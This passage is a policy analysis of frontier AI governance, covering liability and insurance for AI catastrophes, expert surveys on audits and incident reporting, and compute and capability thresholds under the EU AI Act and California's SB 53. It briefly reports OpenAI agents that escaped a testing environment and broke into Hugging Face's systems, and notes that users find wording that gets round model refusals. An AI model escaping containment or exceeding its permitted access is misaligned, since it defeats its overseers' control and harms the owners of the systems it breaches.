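Liability gives the developer the right incentive for the smaller disaster, because the programme is worth up to $200 million a year to both society and the developer. For the larger disaster, which is 25 times as harmful, the programme is worth up to $5 billion a year to society, but the developer would spend at most $250 million, only a quarter more than for the smaller one. Lawyers call a company in this position judgment-proof.

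Damages from an AI catastrophe could reach a trillion dollars. Noema gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people, which would bankrupt the developer and exhaust any plausible insurance policy. Compensation of only $1 million for each death would total $1 trillion. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of a law review article, argues that most of the expected harm from AI probably lies in cases where nobody could enforce an award of damages, such as human extinction.

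### Insurance, shared liability and punitive damages

Compulsory insurance is the most familiar response. LawAI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) compares it with car insurance, which guarantees some money for victims and rewards careful drivers with lower premiums. Suppose the law required the developer in the example above to carry $200 billion of cover, and the insurer charged exactly what it expected to pay out. The premium for the larger disaster would be $2 billion a year without the safety programme and $1 billion with it. The programme would therefore save the developer $1 billion a year in premiums, whereas liability alone gave it reason to spend no more than $250 million.

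The effect of insurance depends on whether the insurer can tell a safe developer from a careless one. If it charges both the same premium, insurance makes the problem worse, because developers no longer fear the losses the policy covers and gain nothing by being careful.

Insurers may not want to cover AI risks. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* warned that insurers seemed ready to exclude some or all uses of AI from the next round of policies because they considered the risks too broad and obscure to price. That warning was about ordinary business policies, and an unprecedented catastrophe is even harder to price. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, replies that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same for the most severe AI risks.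 This would produce an estimate to debate but would not make it accurate, and there is even less historical data on AI catastrophes than on terrorist attacks.

Insurers can also lack the money to pay damages. Reti and Weil (2026), in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, suggest catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use for hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors put up money and earn a high rate of interest, but lose some or all of their investment if a specified disaster occurs. If investors demanded more interest from developers they thought unsafe, the bonds would also give those developers a financial reason to be more careful.

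Trout (2024) proposes a federal indemnity programme instead. Developers who train models above a computing-power threshold would have to join and pay fees based on their risk. Trout prefers this to government backing for private insurers because it lets the government set developers' incentives directly. A state can pay for far larger disasters than an insurer can, but Trout concedes that governments are also judgment-proof when the risk is existential.

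Another proposal, from a post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025), is for frontier companies to share liability for catastrophic damages beyond what the company at fault can pay. It follows the model of American guaranty associations, through which insurers cover the policies of a failed competitor. If five developers were each worth $50 billion, the victims of a trillion-dollar disaster could collect $250 billion instead of $50 billion.

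Sharing liability hardly changes the incentives of the developer that causes the disaster, because it loses everything either way. The extra pressure has to come from the other four, who now have a strong reason to care how their competitor behaves but would need a way to influence it. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) describes one, a mutual insurer whose frontier-company members would enforce standards, review one another's incidents and pool safety research. Companies may write lenient rules for themselves, but Dattani argues that having their own money at stake would discourage this.

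All these schemes are meant to raise more money to pay for a disaster. Punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation, could work without that money. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* proposes using them more, alongside strict liability and compulsory insurance, so that developers pay in smaller cases for the risk of disasters whose damages they could never cover.

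In the trillion-dollar example, the victims could never collect $950 billion of the harm. Suppose the same carelessness causes, on average, 100 smaller accidents for every such disaster, and each smaller accident does $100 million of damage. A court could charge the developer an extra $9.5 billion in each small case. Over time, the developer would then expect to pay for the full risk while it still had the money.

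This is far from current practice. A punitive award of $9.5 billion would be 95 times the compensation, and the US Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards far above nine times the compensation would satisfy the Constitution. A court would also have to estimate how many near misses occur for each catastrophe, which nobody knows.

Developers might also block only the particular failures that lead to lawsuits and leave the deeper fault unfixed, so everyone else would lose the early warnings that small accidents provide. Courts could limit this by awarding the extra damages only where the cheapest way to prevent the small accident would also have made the catastrophe less likely.

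Heavy liability can also undermine the measure the RAND panel liked best. If a researcher reports a flaw and the developer is slow to fix it, the report becomes evidence in a later lawsuit that the developer knew about the flaw. A cautious legal department might therefore prefer that researchers not look for flaws. ARI's *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025), which deals with AI agents that act on a user's behalf, describes two alternatives to plain liability. One is to grant developers immunity in return for audits and transparency, which removes the reason to hide flaws but relies heavily on the quality of the audits. The other is a no-fault fund that compensates victims without a finding of blame. A fund pays people quickly, but it makes developers more careful only if safer developers contribute less.

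The cases now before the courts are much smaller. Reti and Weil point to seven families who sued frontier developers in November 2025, alleging that chatbots had induced psychosis and encouraged suicide. Rulings in such cases could settle who is responsible for a model's output, which would also matter in a larger case, but they will reveal little about damages that exceed a company's assets.

### A small American panel in early 2025

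The RAND panel had 24 members, so each expert accounted for about four percentage points. Inviting a few different experts could have changed the order of categories that finished close together. All the experts were based in the United States, and their doubts about feasibility were largely about American politics. Those doubts are of little help to a government in Europe, where the AI Act already imposes mandatory duties.

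The categories were also broad. "Mandatory audits" could mean a yearly check that a company follows its own safety plan, or inspectors with full access to every model. Experts who rejected the category may have had the more demanding version in mind, so a legislator with a modest bill cannot tell whether their judgment applies to it. For this reason, RAND's ROMPER method breaks such categories into specific laws.

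Federal policy has so far followed the course the panel expected. The Hoover Institution paper lists a December 2025 order that sought to override state AI regulation, a March 2026 framework that urged Congress to set a uniform national standard, and a June 2026 order under which frontier developers may voluntarily share models with federal evaluators. The June order is a weaker version of a draft the president had withdrawn, and it expressly rules out any reading that would authorise mandatory licensing.

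The states have been less predictable. Romanosky and colleagues expected that progress might depend on them, and California passed its disclosure law later in 2025. But Illinois enacted its audit mandate only 17 months after the panel had placed mandatory audits among the least promising options. An expert who called audits unfeasible in February 2025 may have been right about Congress but wrong about the Illinois legislature, and a single rating for audits doesn't distinguish federal from state feasibility.

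State action may also be the best chance for stricter rules. Rubenstein (2026), in *The Myth of Inevitability*, argues that unless Congress acts, the states have a political opening and a moral duty to protect their citizens. Tort law is mostly state law, so states could also introduce strict liability or require insurance on their own. A federal law overriding state AI laws could block such measures, depending on its scope.

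RAND suggests that decisionmakers may do well to focus on the more promising categories that need no federal involvement. A later RAND report, Cibralic, Predd and Girven's *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (2026), similarly asks what businesses and civil society can do. Whether the advice is sound depends on how much each measure would achieve. Suppose a safe harbour would remove 2 percent of a risk and has an 80 percent chance of adoption, while a mandatory audit would remove 30 percent and has a 10 percent chance. The expected reductions are 1.6 percent and 3 percent, so the audit would be the better measure to pursue. If the audit would remove only 10 percent of the risk, its expected reduction falls to 1 percent and the safe harbour would be better.

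## Audits, incident reports and other duties on developers: the survey of 27 measures

The RAND panel put mandatory audits among its least promising options, but two earlier surveys had found strong expert support for auditing AI developers. For the first, *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) sent 50 statements to 92 experts, 51 of whom replied. Each statement named something that "AGI labs" should do. These are companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, whose stated goal is to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks.

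On average, 85 percent of respondents supported each practice, and all but one of the 50 practices had majority support. Third-party audits of models, risk assessments before deployment and external red teaming each had 98 percent support. Respondents were least enthusiastic about dealings between competitors. On a scale from −2 to 2, a duty to notify other labs before deploying a powerful model scored 0.4, compared with 1.8 for model audits.

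The wording accounts for some of this high agreement. In the full list in *New Survey*, the team's own summary, the statement on audits reads "AGI labs should commission third-party model audits before deploying powerful models". It doesn't specify what the auditor may see, who chooses the auditor or what happens if the model fails. Other statements call for "appropriate" restrictions or "adequate" measures, which are hard to oppose. The median respondent finished in 11 minutes, or roughly 15 seconds per statement. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that the abstract wording probably raised agreement, but they consider it useful for finding ideas that others can then make concrete.

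Two reviewers for the Unjournal, an organisation that commissions public evaluations of research, rated the paper highly but questioned its sample and wording. *Unjournal evaluation of Towards best practices in AGI safety* reports that one asked whether respondents would still support audits that significantly delayed a product. The reviewers also noted that over 40 percent of respondents worked at AGI labs, and that some of the statements came from what those labs already did or planned to do. Companies may therefore have been endorsing their own practices. The list of statements gives this concern some support, because it includes bug bounties and background checks but no protection for whistleblowers.

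Respondents from the labs agreed with the statements more than others did, averaging 1.54, compared with 1.16 for academics and 1.36 for civil society. They seemed less supportive than other respondents of measures that would involve the government or stop work. Notifying a state body before deployment scored 0.5 among lab respondents and 1.5 among academics, and pausing training when a model shows dangerous abilities scored 1.4 among lab respondents and 1.9 among everyone else. These two differences could be due to chance, because the survey had only 25 lab respondents and 13 academics.

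The survey was meant to help turn company practice into law. Schuett and colleagues described a process in which companies experiment, best practices emerge, standards bodies adopt them and legislators make them binding. Audits have since gone through much of this process. In 2023 OpenAI had only announced plans to commission them, and in 2026 Illinois made them compulsory for the largest developers.

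### Twenty-seven measures against four risks

In a survey published in November 2024, Uuk and colleagues asked 76 experts whether each of 27 measures would reduce four risks named in the EU's AI Act. The risks were disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes, help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and harmful bias and discrimination. The EU was then preparing guidance, due by May 2025, for developers of general-purpose AI.

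The 27 measures came from a literature review. Several of them, including customer checks, bug bounties and the registration of large training runs, had also been on the 2023 list. The panel was different this time, with only six members (7.9 percent) from industry, so companies endorsing their own practices cannot explain why it also favoured audits. But few of its members would have known first-hand what a new duty involves for a developer.

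| Measure | 2023: mean agreement that labs should do it (−2 to 2) | 2024: experts who agreed it would reduce a risk (lowest and highest of four risks) |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | 1.7 | 70–91% |
| Risk assessment before deployment | 1.9 | 70–86% |
| Third-party audits before deployment | 1.8 | 62–87% |
| Whistleblower protection | Not on the list | 66–75% |

Each pair of percentages gives the lowest and highest levels of agreement among the experts across the four risks, not a margin of error. For at least one risk, 38 percent of the experts did not agree that audits would reduce it. In 2023, 98 percent supported audits when asked only whether companies should commission them.

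Incident reporting, risk assessments and audits were also the measures the experts included most often in their preferred combinations. More than 40 percent of the experts included each one.

### How the leading measures work

An incident-reporting law requires a developer to notify an authority when its model causes serious harm or nearly does. The law has to define an incident, name the authority and set a deadline, such as the 72 hours that Illinois will allow. The authority can then compare reports from different companies, spot recurring faults and warn developers that have not yet encountered them.

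Incident reports can only help prevent later incidents, so they are valuable when incidents are frequent and small, but much less so when the first one could be a catastrophe, as with a biological weapon. For such risks, the authority depends on hearing about near misses, which are easy to conceal because nobody was hurt. Incident reports may also miss bias. A model that rejects slightly too many job applicants from one group may never cause a single event that anyone would recognise as an incident, because the pattern shows up only in statistics.

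The number of reports is also a poor measure of safety. A developer that has 50 incidents in a year and detects 80 percent of them files 40 reports, while one that has 200 and detects 10 percent files 20, so the more dangerous company looks safer. If regulators or newspapers punish companies for filing many reports, that company has even less reason to improve its monitoring. American aviation reduces this problem by having NASA, which does not regulate airlines, collect confidential reports, and by waiving penalties for many unintentional violations that people report promptly.

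The top score in the 2024 survey should be interpreted with care, because the measure combined incident reports with the sharing of security information, which were separate items in the 2023 survey. Telling a regulator that a model has caused harm and telling competitors about an attempted break-in are different duties with different drawbacks, and an expert who valued only one of them had no way to say so.

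A risk assessment before deployment starts with a list of ways the model could cause harm. The developer tests whether the model has the abilities each would require, estimates how likely the harm is with safeguards in place, and compares the result with the level of risk it has decided to accept. It can then release the model, add safeguards and test again, or hold the model back. Dealing with a problem at this stage causes relatively little disruption, since nobody outside the company is using the model yet.

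The developer usually makes all of these judgements itself, including how much risk is acceptable, and has little established guidance to follow. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that most AI risk-management standards predate frontier models and were meant for narrow systems, which do one kind of task. An assessor can list the foreseeable failures of a program that reads X-rays far more completely than those of a model that writes software, gives legal advice and controls other programs.

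The timing of assessments is another weakness. When OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face's systems, they had escaped from a testing environment, so an assessment scheduled just before a public release could have come too late. In 2023 the experts gave only moderate support, a score of 1.0, to the idea that labs should assess a model's risks before using it internally, as they would before an external release. A law that defines deployment as release to customers would also leave internal use uncovered.

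In a third-party audit, an outsider repeats or checks part of this work. The developer and the auditor agree on the questions and the terms of access, the auditor tests the model or examines records, and the developer responds to the findings before some version of them is published. The experts in the 2023 survey preferred audits of models (1.8) to audits of how a company is governed (1.3). If a model helps with cyberattacks, a model audit can establish that, but it takes a governance audit to establish whether managers knew when they released it.

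Experts who approved of "third-party audits" in a questionnaire probably did not imagine access as restricted as it was in the Hugging Face investigation. The choice of auditor also matters, because a firm that depends on a developer for its next contract has a reason to avoid awkward findings.

Whistleblower protection is meant for cases in which a company controls what outsiders can see. An employee may know, for example, that the company left a failed test out of its risk assessment or chose not to call an event an incident. The protection bars developers from dismissing or otherwise punishing employees who report a danger, and from using confidentiality agreements to silence them. It also gives employees an authority to report to. It has to cover dangers as well as crimes, because a developer can make a reckless decision about a new model without breaking any law.

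Agreement on whistleblower protection varied by only nine percentage points across the four risks, compared with 25 for audits, possibly because an employee can report any kind of danger, whereas an auditor needs a method for detecting each one. Even with protection against dismissal, a person who wins a case against one developer may struggle to find work at another in a small industry.

### The measures near the bottom

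In the 2024 ranking, changes to the model itself placed below outside scrutiny. Harmlessness training, which teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests, and unlearning, which tries to remove dangerous knowledge after training, were near the bottom. Restrictions on fine-tuning (further training that adapts a model to a particular use) and filtering the training data also ranked low.

The experts stressed external scrutiny, evaluation before harm occurs and transparency as the principles behind effective measures. An inspector can apply all three without knowing in advance which technical fix will work. The technical measures also have known weaknesses, since users often find wording that gets round a model's refusals, and further training can bring back knowledge that unlearning seemed to have removed. These methods change quickly, though, so a low rating from 2024 is a less reliable guide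 to them today than it would be to a legal duty.

Registering large training runs with the government also ranked near the bottom. In 2023 it had scored 1.1, the lowest of the statements about developing models, and Schuett and colleagues suspected that respondents were unsure which state body would receive the information. Registration alone doesn't make a model safer. It helps a government identify which training runs to examine, so its value depends on whether officials have the power and skill to act.

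The low ranking of bug bounties is more surprising, because the RAND panel liked incentives to find and disclose risks. The two results are compatible, since ease of adoption mattered to the RAND panel but not in the survey, which was about how much each measure would reduce risk.

### Perfect execution and presumed feasibility

Uuk and colleagues told their experts to assume that the law required each measure, that developers carried it out well and that competent authorities oversaw it. These assumptions separate effectiveness from the other criteria. That explains much of the apparent conflict with RAND, whose experts took American politics into account.

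The assumption can change which measure looks better. Suppose a well-run audit would prevent half of all serious incidents, but only one audit in three is well run and the others are useless. Requiring audits would then prevent a sixth of serious incidents. A measure that prevents a fifth of them no matter how badly companies carry it out would be the better choice, although it would rank far lower in the survey.

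Assuming good implementation probably raises the ratings of audits and risk assessments more than those of most other measures, because their value depends so heavily on the quality of the work. A careless audit may even do harm by persuading customers that someone competent has checked the model. By comparison, a badly run ban on a high-risk use would still stop the companies that obey it. The ranking might therefore change if experts rated the measures as they expected governments and companies to implement them.

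The figures for technical feasibility can overstate experts' confidence because the survey counted each expert as judging a measure feasible unless they marked it as infeasible. Every measure scored 91 percent or more, but experts may have left a measure unmarked out of confidence, ignorance or haste. If 20 experts in a panel of 100 doubt that a measure is feasible but only eight mark it as infeasible, the reported figure is 92 percent, although at most 80 percent of the panel are confident that it is feasible.

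A "don't know" option would have shown the difference. The 2023 survey had one, and a quarter of respondents chose it when asked about enterprise risk management, even though this general framework for managing risk across a company was familiar in other industries.

The 91 percent figure is also hard to apply to a specific law. Brundage and colleagues regard the deepest audits as not yet feasible, so a single answer about "audits" cannot be right for every kind of audit. For each of the 27 measures, few surveyed experts saw an obvious technical obstacle to implementing it in some form.

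### How much risk would mitigation remove?

An expert may agree that a measure would reduce a risk but expect the reduction to be tiny. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring the size of the effect. This MIT-led Delphi study ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of its 272 experts, who came from 37 countries, completed all three.

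The experts rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people judged each one. For every risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or comparable damage to something intangible, such as democracy. They rated each risk once under "business as usual", in which companies and governments continue existing practices but add no AI-specific measures, and again under "pragmatic mitigations".

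With pragmatic mitigations, the number of risks with at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe fell from 18 of 24 to five. This count makes mitigation look more effective than the underlying estimates do, because a risk leaves the list whether its probability drops from 10.5 to 9.5 percent or all the way to zero. For four of the five most severe risks, the average estimates changed as follows.

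| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations | Approximate reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 43% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% | 39% |
| Competitive dynamics (a race between developers or states) | 16.6% | 7% | 58% |

The experts expected mitigation to remove around half of these risks, and none of the 24 fell below 5 percent. Saeri and colleagues describe the 10 percent line as a reference point and warn that small changes to the definitions of harm could move individual risks across it. Adding up the 24 percentages would not give the chance of at least one catastrophe, because the same event could count under several headings.

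It is unclear what the experts thought would achieve these reductions. The study defined pragmatic mitigations as a scenario in which organisations and governments "make pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to address risks from AI". Saeri and colleagues kept the definition short because they feared that a specific budget would anchor the answers, and they accept that experts may have imagined different policies. For example, one may have pictured compulsory audits while another pictured a few voluntary tests. Business as usual was also open to interpretation, since an expert could reasonably have counted duties that the EU had already enacted as existing practice.

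The estimated reductions in severity were also similar across risks, which adds to the doubt. On the scale from 1 to 5, average severity fell by 0.36 to 0.53 points for each of the 24 risks, which range from privacy violations to weapons. Audits and safety tests should affect some of these far more than others. Many experts may have applied a rough discount for "some mitigation" instead of thinking through what would work against each risk. Saeri and colleagues also say they can't tell whether the larger falls reflect risks that are easier to reduce or estimates that started higher.

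The absolute probabilities may be too high. The panelists were specialists in AI risk, some of whom had volunteered, and specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than forecasters with proven records do. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of 0.01 to 0.35 percent by 2030, but for a much worse catastrophe of around 800 million deaths. The MIT study's financial threshold is far easier to meet. Saeri and colleagues first set it at $10 billion, then raised it when a pilot test showed that some of the risks already cost more than that every year.

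The experts agreed more clearly about who should act. They gave most of the responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies, and judged users and the wider public to be the most vulnerable. That division is an argument for legal duties on developers, because a company pays the full cost of extra testing but receives only part of the benefit. The experts were not asked which duties would work or how much they would cost.

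Audits and incident reports cannot address all five of the risks that stayed above 10 percent. They might reveal dangerous capabilities or help to prevent a cyberattack, but the other three risks (environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power) can grow worse even when every model works as intended. A model that puts millions of people out of work could, for example, correctly pass an audit. Saeri and colleagues suggest addressing the economic and political risks through competition policy and labour protections, which the 2023 and 2024 surveys largely did not cover.

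## Compute, capability and risk thresholds: a survey of 166 experts

Any law that requires audits or risk assessments has to specify which models need them. Regulators can't examine every model to decide this, so they rely on thresholds. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked experts who should set these thresholds, what they should measure and what should happen when a model crosses one. Jonas Schuett, who also led the 2023 survey on AGI labs, worked with OECD staff on this one. In autumn 2024 the team invited 379 experts, of whom 166 (43.8 percent) took part. The participants rated 98 statements from −2 ("strongly disagree") to 2 ("strongly agree"). A separate public consultation drew 45 participants.

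### Four kinds of threshold

The survey covered four main kinds of threshold. For each one, the last column of the table gives the experts' average agreement that some thresholds should be of that kind.

| Threshold | What it measures | What crossing it can trigger | Agreement (−2 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Operations used to train the model | Notice to a regulator; further tests | 0.28 |
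| Capability | What the model can do, set against the safeguards in place | Extra safeguards; a delay or pause until they are ready | 1.13 |
| Red line | Abilities that are unacceptable whatever the safeguards | An end to development; shutdown of a released model | 1.01 |
| Risk | Estimated probability and severity of harm | Further scrutiny; a decision on release | 1.07 |

A law against biological weapons could use all four. A compute threshold could require developers to test any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A capability threshold could require developers to add filters and check customers before selling a model that helps novices grow a dangerous virus. A red line could forbid any model that can design a new virus and direct its production unaided. A risk threshold could bar the release of a model whose chance of causing an attack that kills 1,000 people is more than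 one in 100,000 per year.

The thresholds that are easiest to measure are the least closely related to harm. An inspector with the right records can count the operations used to train a model, but can infer little from the total about the model's risks involving viruses. The risk threshold addresses the harm directly, but nobody knows how to estimate a one in 100,000 probability of harm for a new model.

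The terms are not standard. Schuett and colleagues note that OpenAI uses "risk thresholds" in its safety framework for what others call capability thresholds. Some people use "capability threshold" for the ability alone, without the safeguards.

The best-known red lines come from a March 2024 statement by Western and Chinese scientists. They proposed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without human approval, seek undue power, substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own, or consistently mislead its developers about any of these. The wording still leaves room for dispute. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems on their own, but whether they crossed the red line on cyberattacks depends on how much damage counts as serious.

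### Where the experts agreed

The statement with the highest average score (1.56) was that outsiders should be able to verify whether a model has exceeded a threshold. The statements that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set (1.54) and that governments should be able to enforce thresholds (1.46) scored nearly as high. The experts preferred accredited third parties as verifiers (1.28) to state bodies (0.89) or the companies themselves (0.79).

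The experts firmly rejected leaving thresholds to companies alone (−1.43) and, more mildly, to governments alone (−0.42). They favoured panels that also include academics, civil society and affected people (1.08). On average they were neutral (−0.03) about governments setting the outer bounds and companies filling in the details. California's law works roughly this way, since the state sets the compute threshold and the largest developers choose their own capability thresholds.

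The experts agreed less about what should happen when a model exceeds a threshold. They supported a threshold above which risk is unacceptable (1.25), but averaged zero on whether to avoid a strict rule against releasing models above a risk threshold. Distrust of risk estimates probably explains this apparent inconsistency. The experts agreed that reliable methods for estimating risk are lacking (1.23) and that companies may play down risks to stay below a threshold (1.44). A strict rule would give companies a stronger reason to do so.

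Participation fell during the survey, from around 160 answers per statement in the first question to about 113 in the last, so the results on what companies should do after crossing a threshold rest on a smaller group. The survey had no question on whether thresholds are a good idea, and Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that this may have suggested to respondents that they are.

### The split over compute

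Of the 98 statements, the experts disagreed most about whether some thresholds should be defined by training compute. The standard deviation of their answers, a measure of spread around the average, was 0.97. An even split between "somewhat agree" and "somewhat disagree" would give 1, and an even split between the two extremes would give 2. The experts therefore did not form two large groups with strong opposing views.

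The experts agreed that nobody should use compute alone to decide whether a system poses unacceptable risks (1.20). People who want compute as a first filter and people who don't want compute thresholds at all can both accept that statement, so the agreement is weak evidence for either view.

The statement that compute thresholds should identify systems for further scrutiny is a better test, and it scored 0.68. Private-sector respondents averaged −0.17 and everyone else averaged 0.79. This was the widest gap between the sectors that the survey reported, although only about 25 respondents came from the private sector. Companies may prefer capability thresholds because they usually run the tests themselves, whereas a compute threshold applies regardless of how safe they believe their model is.

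Many experts had no firm view on the details. The statement that there should be at least two tiers of compute threshold had the highest share of "I don't know" answers of any statement (13.7 percent), and another 24.2 percent neither agreed nor disagreed with it.

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argue for using compute as a first filter because it correlates with capabilities and risks, regulators can measure it early, and outsiders can verify it. A developer has to reserve chips before it starts training, so it knows roughly how many operations it will use. For example, 20,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second need about 145 days to reach 10^26. The company that rents out the chips can check the developer's estimate against its own records. Small developers can't afford such a run, so a compute threshold also spares them the cost of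 proving that their models are harmless.

Early warning is the one advantage unique to compute thresholds, because nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. But the surveyed experts gave only 0.46 to checking before training whether a system exceeds any threshold, compared with 1.46 for checking before release. Early warning matters most for harms that can happen before release, such as the model being stolen or escaping from a testing environment.

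In the public consultation, the most common objection to compute thresholds was that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk, which 25 of the 45 participants mentioned. Better training data can improve a model without extra compute. A narrow model trained on genetic data could be dangerous at a scale where a chatbot would be harmless.

Developers can also game the threshold by stopping a training run just below it or training a small model to imitate a large one. They can also let a finished model reason for longer or run many copies of it at once, which can produce much better results without adding to its training compute.

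How much these objections matter depends on what a developer must do after crossing the threshold. If the developer must only run tests and notify an agency, wrongly including a safe model wastes some money. Using the same threshold to ban models would be much harder to defend. Heim and Koessler accept that compute is an imperfect proxy and recommend it only for deciding which models deserve a closer look. Even this use fails when a dangerous model falls below the threshold, because nobody is required to examine it.

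### What the EU and California count

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it has "high-impact capabilities", quoted in *EU Commission publishes guidelines on general purpose AI obligations*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss, as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has such capabilities, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. California's Senate Bill 53 instead defines a frontier model directly by compute, as one trained with more than 10^26 operations.

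| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 10^25 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Compute counted | Pre-training, generating synthetic data, fine-tuning and other steps that improve the model | The original training run and later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications |
| Can a developer above it object? | Yes, by contesting the presumption | No |
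| Can the law reach a model below it? | Yes, the Commission can designate one | No |
| Who can change the number? | The Commission | The legislature, with yearly advice from a state department |

The EU's method of counting compute comes from Commission guidelines, which PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* summarises. The guidelines don't bind the courts, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or expecting to reach it, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*.

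Whether a model is covered can depend on how a rule treats synthetic data, meaning training material generated by another model. If a developer spends 6 × 10^25 operations generating text with a large model and then 5 × 10^25 training a new model on it, the total under the EU's method is 1.1 × 10^26. California's definition doesn't mention synthetic data, so the developer could argue that only the 5 × 10^25 counts and that the new model is not a frontier model.

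The guidelines also cover distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that a smaller variant still counts as a general-purpose model if the model it came from did. Without this rule, a developer could avoid its legal duties by making a smaller version of its model.

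The EU's definition combines a standard that rises every year, "the most advanced models", with a compute threshold that stays at 10^25 until the Commission changes it. The developer of a model that barely passes 10^25 can contest the presumption if the model is far behind the leaders. If a very efficient model matches the leaders with less compute, the Commission has to notice and designate it. California's law allows for neither correction, so its coverage depends entirely on whether 10^26 is the right threshold.

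### How a fixed threshold ages

Developers need less compute each year to reach a given level of ability, because they find better algorithms and training data. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how much less. The team, from the research group Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, first combined 1,324 results for 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability score for each model. They then modelled the score as

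capability = k × log(training compute) + b

where k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes within the same family, which share a training recipe. With k fixed at 0.168, any remaining improvement must come from b, which rose by 0.297 per year among the leading models. The compute needed for a given score therefore falls each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

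At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today will take about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and 2.8 × 10^24 in two. But Ho and colleagues call their estimate highly uncertain, with a range from no improvement to a fiftyfold reduction in the operations needed each year.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | After one year | After two years | Falls below 10^25 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10^26 | 10^26 | Never |
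| Sixfold | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 15 months |
| Fiftyfold | 2 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^22 | 7 months |

On the central estimate, a model with that capability could fall outside California's definition almost immediately and outside the EU's presumption in just over a year. The range is wide because only three model families, all versions of Meta's Llama, had enough data to estimate k. Two gave yearly falls of about fourfold and fivefold, and the third gave a twentyfold fall, which the team doubts. The calculation also assumes that efficiency improves equally fast at every scale, and it measures general benchmark performance rather than the ability to do harm.

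In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with under 10^26 operations, and in many cases considerably fewer. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Anthropic has clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning, which California's definition also counts. Most of the year's Claude models would therefore not be frontier models under California's law, and its duties for each new frontier model would not apply to them. A reply to the post points out that Anthropic's strongest models may still have used more. Training one such model is enough to make Anthropic a frontier developer, so the law would still cover the company.

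David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that the threshold of 10^25 operations in a draft federal bill is too low. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his argument that leading models use about 100 times as many operations, roughly 10^27, and that the costs would fall on smaller developers and help their richer competitors. As chips get cheaper, more of those developers will be able to afford a training run above 10^25. Exempting companies with low revenue would answer much of this objection without raising the threshold.

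Legislators would have to lower a compute threshold as efficiency improves to keep covering models with a particular dangerous ability, but raise it as budgets grow to keep covering only the few largest projects. No single number can do both for long, so periodic updates, which the surveyed experts strongly supported (1.47), can't solve the problem until legislators choose one of these goals.

### Capability tests as triggers

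Capability thresholds avoid this problem because they concern what a model can do, however little compute went into it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes how some developers use them. The developer specifies in advance an ability that would pose an intolerable risk without sufficient safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical training make a biological weapon, and then tests the model for it. In one kind of test, novices attempt a simulation of the key steps, some with the model and some without, and the developer measures how much the model improves their success rate.

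Such a test is expensive, and its result can be hard to interpret. Suppose 5 of 50 novices succeed without the model and 10 of 50 with it. The model may have doubled the success rate, but a difference of five people could easily be due to chance. Even if the doubling is real, someone has to decide whether it is too much. The surveyed experts gave moderate support (0.61) to basing capability thresholds on such studies, and more support (1.05) to basing them on threat models, which describe how an ability could lead to harm.

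They also agreed that the limitations of current tests make capability thresholds hard to set and apply (1.21). Private-sector respondents agreed less strongly (0.67, compared with 1.45 for everyone else). The problem has persisted since 2024. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update from the testing organisation METR, reports that abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. One common difficulty is that once every leading model scores close to 100 percent on a test, the test can no longer show which is more capable.

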